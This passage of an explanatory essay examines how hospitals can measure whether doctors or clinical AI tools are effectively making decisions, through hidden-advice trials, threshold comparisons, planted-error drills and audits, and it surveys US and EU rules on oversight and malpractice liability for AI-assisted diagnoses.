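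This method measures influence well but takes much longer to detect harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting the invented rise in agreement from 81% to 93%, a hospital would need about 120 patients in each group, one with advice and one without. Detecting Team A's improvement in accuracy would take about 610 in each group, and detecting Team B's decline would take about 6,500. A hospital could therefore learn within weeks that a system influences its doctors but need years to learn that it makes them slightly less accurate.

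Hiding the advice may deprive some patients of a benefit. Hiding it for 120 patients causes about seven extra errors if the doctors are like Team A, but prevents about two if they are like Team B. Withholding the advice at random is defensible while the hospital doesn't know which team its doctors resemble, but not once good evidence shows that the advice saves lives.

The method Ben-Michael describes for comparing the person, the AI and the two together requires that the AI's advice affect outcomes only through the person's decision. A discharge recommendation that also goes to the staff who assign beds would break this condition.

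The experiment can also change how people respond to advice, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues. For example, a doctor who sees advice for half her patients may learn its pattern and apply it to the others. To check for this, a hospital could show some doctors advice for 50% of their patients and others for 95%, choosing the patients at random. If the two groups respond differently to the advice they see, the estimate depends on how much advice the experiment provides. Researchers have rarely used such designs to study AI advice.

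### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Some systems send an alert only when a score reaches a fixed threshold. Patients just below the threshold should be much like those just above it, so a sudden change in treatment or outcomes at that point is probably an effect of the alert. If doctors order a test for 20% of patients just below the threshold and 55% just above it, the alert raises the testing rate there by about 35 percentage points. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) explains this method, which is called regression discontinuity.

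*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines a system at Stanford Hospital that calculated each patient's risk of deteriorating every 15 minutes, on a scale from 0 to 100. When a score reached 65, the system alerted the nurse and the physician and asked them to meet and work through a checklist. Of the 9,938 patients, 963 had a peak score within seven points of that threshold.

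At the threshold score of 65, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or had a cardiopulmonary arrest (95% interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no significant change at that score among patients whose scores the staff never saw, which supports the result. But the interval included zero when they widened the comparison beyond nine points on either side. Staff also decide when to call a response team or move a patient, so the alert may have changed their decisions as well as how ill patients became. The study found no clear effect on deaths.

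This method takes little extra work when a hospital already keeps good records, and nobody has to withhold an alert from a patient who qualifies. However, it applies only to patients near the threshold. It also measures the combined effect of the score, alert and meeting, so the Stanford result doesn't show how much the score alone influenced anyone.

Using each patient's highest score can also bias the comparison, because treatment can change that score. Suppose an alert at 66 leads to treatment that keeps a patient's score from rising to 72. His highest score is now 66, so the analysis compares him with untreated patients who peaked at 64, although without treatment he would have become sicker than they did. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) gives an invented example in which an alert that lowers risk by 4 percentage points appears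 to raise it by 1.

If alerts only lower later scores, or only raise them, this bias comes with a jump in the number of patients at the threshold. But if alerts lower some scores and raise others, the two effects can offset each other, leaving no jump even though the result is biased. Gallo and colleagues acknowledged that alerts might affect later scores. They found no bunching at the threshold and little delay between a patient's first score of 65 or more and the highest score. Hait did not reassess their data.

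A possible remedy is to use each patient's first score. Some patients who start just below the threshold will receive an alert later, so the analysis has to allow for them. Suppose everyone just above the threshold gets an alert, 40% of those just below eventually get one, and the outcomes differ by 3 points. Dividing 3 by the difference in alert rates, 0.6, gives an estimated effect of 5 points. In Hait's model, this works if early and late alerts have the same effect, which may not be true of patients whose condition is worsening quickly.

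### Planting errors

A hospital can test whether doctors catch mistakes by deliberately planting some. EDPS describes a similar method already used in airport security, called Threat Image Projection. It inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they found them.

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose doing this with AI advice. An organization first chooses an error that a competent person would avoid when working alone. It then assesses the risk, runs the drill, checks for harm, and helps people who missed the error. In their medical example, an AI system drafts emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake. The software stops the doctor from sending any email during the drill, and she can suspend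 drills if she has an urgent message.

At that rate, a doctor who sends 40 emails a day would see a planted error about once every five working weeks. That is too few to judge her individually, but 50 such doctors would together see about 100 in ten weeks. If they caught 70 of those, their estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

Drills involve deceiving staff, so the hospital should announce the program but not the timing. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them toward unmonitored AI tools. They propose a randomized trial but report no results, so it isn't yet clear that drills make doctors better at catching real errors. A high catch rate may also just mean that the planted errors were easier to spot than the system's own.

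Planted errors may also give people a reason to keep checking. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how hard and costly it is to motivate people to oversee systems that rarely fail. A doctor who may see a planted error this month has more reason to check than one who expects a real error next year. But she may also check more carefully than she would without the drills, so their results may overstate how careful she would otherwise be.

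### Auditing accepted and overridden cases

Hospitals naturally investigate overrides because they are few and easy to find, but a hospital that audited only overrides would miss most of the errors both teams made in the invented example. Team A made 30 errors by overriding the system and 110 by accepting wrong advice. Team B made 70 by overriding it and 150 by accepting wrong advice.

Later medical evidence can sometimes show who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines a system in clinical use that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Follow-up scans supported their overrides more often when they had added a clot than when they had rejected one the system reported. A hospital should therefore check radiologists' decisions on negative and positive results separately. But follow-up scans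 are an imperfect test because doctors don't repeat every scan, and a clot may disappear with treatment.

Where no later test settles the matter, reviewers have to judge the records, and they often disagree. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians graded visits at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network that uses AI Consult. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two reviewers scored only 0.22 to 0.29 across four kinds of error. If each reviewer finds errors in 10% of visits, a score of 0.25 means that when one reports an error, the other does too only about a third of the time.

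AI Consult also provides a cheaper measure. It gives a red rating for serious concerns, so the researchers could count how many visits started red and how many ended red. For clinicians at the 10th percentile, who left few concerns unresolved, the share of visits ending red fell from 20% to zero. Clinicians at the 90th percentile got worse toward the end, possibly because they had disengaged, and an average would have hidden this. The measure shows only whether visits ended without a red rating, so the hospital still needs reviewers to check whether the tool was right.

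Audits take a lot of professional time and cover only decisions already made. EDPS also warns that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It suggests including a representative range of people and checking more of the risky or low-confidence cases. Reviewers should judge the record before they see the system's advice, or they may repeat its mistakes.

### Review times and model updates

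Review time is the easiest measure to collect, because software can record it for every case. A doctor who approves a 900-word note after eight seconds has not read it, since that would take over three and a half minutes at 250 words a minute. She may still have examined the patient herself and known what to write. A long review doesn't prove she was careful either, because she may have left the file open while she answered the phone. Time logs are also a form of surveillance, and if the hospital sets a minimum time, some staff will wait before they click without reading any more. The logs are best used to decide where to audit.

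A hospital can use a model update to estimate how much the AI's advice influences doctors, without running an experiment. It runs the old and new versions on the same records and finds the kinds of patient for whom the advice changed. Suppose the old version recommended admission for one such group, and doctors discharged 20% of them. The new version recommends discharge, and doctors now discharge 65%. Over the same period, discharges rose by 3 points among patients whose advice stayed the same. The change in advice then accounts for about 42 points of the 45-point rise.

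The software fault in Allegheny County allowed a similar comparison of wrong and corrected scores. The effects of planned updates are harder to interpret, since hospitals often retrain staff at the same time and doctors may be wary of a new version. The comparison takes little effort if the hospital keeps the old model, but it comes too late for anyone the new model has already harmed. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom studied how reliance changes as a system's performance changes.

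### A monitoring plan for one tool

A hospital might combine these methods for the system that recommends discharging emergency patients. Suppose 50 doctors use it for 6,000 patients every three months, and the doctors' first judgments and the system's advice are right as often as in the invented example.

Before release, 20 of the doctors each judge 60 past cases, first alone and then with advice that is wrong in a quarter of them. That gives about 127 judgments for estimating RAIR and 140 for RSR, with margins of error of roughly 8 points. The real margins will be somewhat wider because each doctor's answers tend to resemble one another. The hospital puts both rates and the system's real error rate into the formula for the change in accuracy, and releases the tool only if the result is a clear gain.

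| Measure after release | Sample every three months | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with the advice hidden | 300 patients | Effect of the advice on agreement, within about 4.5 points |
| First judgments before the advice | 300 patients, with about 57 disagreements | Switch rate, within about 13 points |
| Planted errors in practice cases | 100, two for each doctor | Share of errors caught, within about 9 points |
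| Audit of accepted discharges | 300 patients | Rate of serious errors |
| Audit of overrides | 100 patients | Share of overrides that were right, within about 10 points |
| Review time and records opened | All patients | Where to look more closely |

The doctors practice on old cases because a planted error is too dangerous in a busy emergency department. Each doctor gets ten cases, eight with sound advice. Two reviewers audit every sampled record. At three minutes per practice case, ten minutes per audit and one minute per first judgment, the plan takes about 163 hours every three months, or roughly a third of one full-time doctor's hours.

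The hospital should decide before release what audit result would make it withdraw the tool's advice, because nobody yet has a result to defend. Suppose 1% of discharges were serious errors before the hospital had the tool. It could agree to withdraw the advice if auditors find eight or more serious errors among 300 accepted discharges. If the tool has made no difference, about 1% of audits would reach that threshold by chance. If the true error rate has risen to 4%, an audit would reach it about 91% of the time. If the rate has only doubled, an audit would reach it about 26% of the time, so the hospital should also add up results over several audits. The hospital should immediately investigate any death that the advice may have contributed to, whatever the error count.

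The planted errors can give an earlier warning. If doctors caught 70 of 100 in the first round and fewer than 60 in a later one, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital could then require doctors to make a first judgment on every recommended discharge, and withdraw the advice if the next round is no better.

The hospital needs a limit on how much the tool influences doctors, separate from any standard for patient outcomes. If doctors still disagree with 19% of the recommendations hidden from them but override only 1% of the ones they see, seeing the advice removes about 95% of disagreements. The tool is then in effect making the decisions, even if patients are doing well. The hospital has to either change how doctors use the tool or acknowledge that it is making the decisions and justify its use on that basis.

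Liu and Liu propose a written safety case that ties a system's authority to evidence from the place where it operates. It includes controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending the system's actions when the conditions supporting that authority no longer hold. For this tool, a downgrade could mean showing the patient's test results without a recommendation. If the hospital withdraws the tool, it should keep the system running silently and compare the hidden advice with what doctors do to decide whether to bring it back. Each major model update needs a new test before release.

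A hospital with a tenth as many patients could not collect these samples in three months. It could pool results with other hospitals that use the same tool, but the pooled average might hide a ward where nobody checks the advice. It would still need to run the planted-error test on its own doctors.

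## What do law and liability push professionals to do?

Whether a hospital tries to find out if the professional or the AI system is deciding depends partly on what the law requires and on who pays when advice harms a patient. American and European law both treat a system that advises a professional more leniently than one that decides, but they set the boundary between the two in different places.

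### The American exemption

In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision support software from the US legal definition of a medical device. Developers can sell exempt software without clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a January 6 version on January 29, gives the agency's current, nonbinding reading of the law. To be exempt, software must meet all four of the law's conditions.

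| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from sensors | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Displays, analyzes or prints medical information | Uses a diagnosis in the record and a published guideline | Uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Advises patients directly |
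| Lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on it | Shows how the patient matches the guideline and which data are missing | Advises on a critical, time-sensitive decision |

The fourth condition matters most for an adjunct system. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by explaining in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected data, such as an absent blood count.

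The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. A system that recommends discharging emergency patients would therefore probably count as a device. Any system that reads mammograms also counts as a device because it analyzes images, even if a radiologist decides every case. Drug interaction alerts can be exempt. Whether the FDA oversees a system is thus only loosely related to who makes the decision.

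The FDA also argues that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency's only citation for its concern about the bias is an aeronautics article from 2004. That is weak support for a rule about medicine, though the pathologists' slightly greater reliance on AI under a countdown is consistent with the FDA's claim. The agency's other reason holds even without automation bias, because a doctor can't review the evidence without time to do so.

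According to Cooley, software had to offer more than one recommendation under the FDA's 2022 guidance. The agency now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it, though it could reverse that policy.

The old rule may not have protected doctors' judgment much. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed the model's errors far more often than those who saw one short answer. A more serious problem with the new policy is that it lets the software present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable," which is a judgment the doctor is supposed to make.

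All four conditions concern what the software does and what its developer intends, so a tool can meet them even if doctors accept every recommendation without opening the evidence. The exemption therefore gives developers a good reason to display the evidence but no reason to check whether doctors read it.

### Europe's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, whether they advise or decide. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Developers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both.

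The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

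*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal study of that clause, finds that a duty of awareness is hard to enforce. It also finds that the Act's focus on developers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A developer can warn doctors about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many patients they see in an hour. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since training didn't make Skitka's students or Qazi's doctors immune to the bias.

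None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the EU amended the Act in July. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). High-risk AI in medical devices generally belongs to the second group.

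The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The regulation also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal protection. It relaxes a separate duty on staff training, so organizations must take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough but no longer have to ensure that they do.

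### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

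In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" seems to give any system whose output a person reviews. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the company what data it held on her, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

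The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Michalsons. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases," as Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, reports. Otherwise, people in OQ's position would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges sent the case back to the German court to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

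The judgment comes close to a test of who effectively makes the decision, but how often a lender refuses people with poor scores shows only how often the lender and the score agree, not how much the score influences the lender. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with a poor score. If its staff would have refused 90% of them without the score because of their debts, the score changed few outcomes. If they would have refused only 40%, the score accounts for more than half of the refusals.

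It is uncertain how far the reasoning extends beyond credit. A patient could argue that a hospital's discharge score is the real decision if doctors almost never depart from it. If a court agreed, Article 22 would also require the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards, because the decision would be based on health data. A hospital in Europe therefore has a legal reason to make sure that its doctors actually review the scores.

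| Rule | What it asks | Does it depend on how people behave? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Does the software let a professional review the basis of its advice? | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Does the design let people oversee and override the system? | Only indirectly |
| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Does the decision-maker draw strongly on the score? | Yes |

There has also been a proposal to weaken Article 22, as part of a wider package of digital laws. The campaign group EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that EU member states dropped the proposal from a draft compromise on the package.

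### Can a law require real oversight?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. If people can't reliably oversee a tool, the requirement only makes it look safe. An agency could win approval for a dubious risk score by promising that a caseworker will check every case, then blame the caseworker when the score is wrong. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea."

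Green would put the burden on the institution, according to a summary of his proposal in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. An agency would have to justify using the system and evaluate it, and the plan would then go through democratic review and approval.

Defenders of oversight requirements can reply that a law could require evidence that the oversight works. For example, an agency would have to show that its caseworkers catch a reasonable share of planted errors before it used a risk score. Article 14 allows for this because it requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively." The delayed technical standards could specify what evidence is enough.

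Anyone who makes this reply concedes much of Green's point, because they no longer treat a person's presence as a safeguard in itself. The remaining dispute is over what to do before there is any evidence. Green would make the agency present its case first, while an ordinary oversight rule lets it go ahead once someone has the power to override the tool. His approach seems better for tools that can take away a person's liberty or children. For a low-risk tool, the cost of a full public review could easily exceed the harm it prevents.

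Evidence requirements have their own problems, since an agency could plant errors that are easy to spot, and a small county may have too few cases for a useful test. The hotline workers in Allegheny County show that people can sometimes oversee a faulty tool well, so not every review is ineffective. But if reviewers fail a fair test, the agency should stop describing their approval as a safeguard. It can redesign the work, drop the tool, or admit that the decision is automated and accept the stricter rules for automated decisions.

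### How jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Regulators mostly deal with developers and institutions, so a lawsuit is the more immediate worry for an individual doctor. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how AI affects how people judge a radiologist who has missed something. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

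More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

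| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | About 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

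The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row, and the patient suffers the same harm. Yet the radiologist loses the case half the time when the AI also missed the bleed, and almost three-quarters of the time when the AI had flagged it. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a warning from the AI, like one from a colleague, gives the radiologist more reason to look again. By a rough calculation, the 17-point rise over the group without AI when the AI flagged the bleed is too large to be chance, but the 6-point drop when the AI missed it could be.

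Jurors see only the cases in which the AI's flag was right. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 flags, and five of them turn out to be real bleeds. Nobody sues over the 95 she got right. If she orders another scan for all 100 patients, she avoids the five lawsuits, but patients and insurers pay for 95 needless scans. Those scans may be justified to find five brain bleeds, but they may not be for small lung spots that are almost certainly harmless, and she still has a legal incentive to order them. Bernstein worries about this kind of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

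Disclosing the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient toward the radiologist. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. In the example above, a lawyer could tell the jury that 95 of 100 such flags were false alarms. But this defense works only if the AI is often wrong. If only two of 100 flags were false alarms, the figure would help the plaintiff. Doctors who disagree with the most accurate systems may therefore get the least protection from disclosure.

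An older experiment also suggests that following AI advice is fairly safe legally. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes a survey in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice to give standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give nonstandard care are probably at less legal risk than many people think.

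Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical cases. A real jury hears experts from both sides and has to reach a verdict together, which could strengthen or weaken these effects. Bettelheim also says there are few precedents. Still, doctors may change how they work because of what they expect a jury to do, even if they never face one.

These incentives conflict with the purpose of an adjunct system. The American exemption assumes that the doctor relies on her own judgment, but jurors may punish her for doing so if she turns out to be wrong. If she follows bad advice instead, the developer can point out that it never intended her to rely mainly on the software.

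Bettelheim reports that in further research by Bernstein's group, double-checking AI results could lower a doctor's malpractice risk and make prospective jurors less likely to think she had fallen short of her duty of care. That would give doctors a reason to do the checking that adjunct systems need, if they can find the time. A hospital could make double-checking easier by recording the doctor's first judgment and her reasons for disagreeing with the AI. But a plaintiff's lawyer might use the same record to show that she dismissed a warning. Doctors who fear this may resist the logging that a hospital needs to find out whether the doctor or the AI is making the decisions.

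### Who should pay for a wrong recommendation?

Doctors may take the blame for AI systems they barely control. They usually don't choose the model, see its training data or set its threshold, and the hospital decides how much time they have to check its output. Yet Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers say this is because people assume the human operator controls how the technology is used.

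In November 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents physicians, called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

Developers also have arguments against being held liable. They never meet the patient, and they can't make a doctor read the evidence on the screen. Liability could also discourage useful tools. Suppose a system prevents 50 serious errors a year and causes five. If the developer has to pay for the five and earns nothing extra for the 50, it may raise the price or not sell the system, and patients would be worse off. But a developer that advertises its system's accuracy wants doctors to rely on it, so it shouldn't be able to profit from that reliance and then tell a court that the doctors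 were wrong to rely on the system.

Injured patients need compensation and have little interest in which defendant pays it. Shielding doctors from liability would leave patients worse off unless someone else had to pay, so the AMA's demand for insurance matters as much as its demand for protection. Proving that a model was defective may also require records and expertise that an injured patient doesn't have. Patients also benefit when doctors have a reason to check a system's advice. A complete shield would remove the penalty for disagreeing with a correct system, but it would also remove the penalty for approving bad advice without checking it.

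A sensible way to divide the liability is to ask who could most easily have prevented the error.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The model underestimates the risk for patients on blood thinners wherever it is used | The developer |
| The hospital uses a model on children that the developer tested only on adults | The hospital |
| The doctor has 30 seconds to review each recommendation | The hospital |
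| The patient is visibly pale, and the doctor approves his discharge without looking at him | The doctor |

Many real cases will fit more than one row. For example, the model may have been wrong about the blood thinner on a night when the hospital was short of staff and the doctor didn't look up. Courts can divide damages among several defendants, but each will have a reason to blame the others, and the patient may wait years for the money.

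Research on reliance could help courts decide what to expect of a doctor. Malpractice law generally compares her with a reasonably careful colleague. In the mammography experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. If most careful colleagues would have made the same mistake, it is hard to call the mistake negligent. A hospital could measure how often doctors catch its own tool's errors by planting errors in practice cases. If 90 of 100 doctors catch a certain kind of error, a doctor who misses it would need to explain why. If only 10 catch it, the hospital should have known that relying on doctors to check for it would fail.
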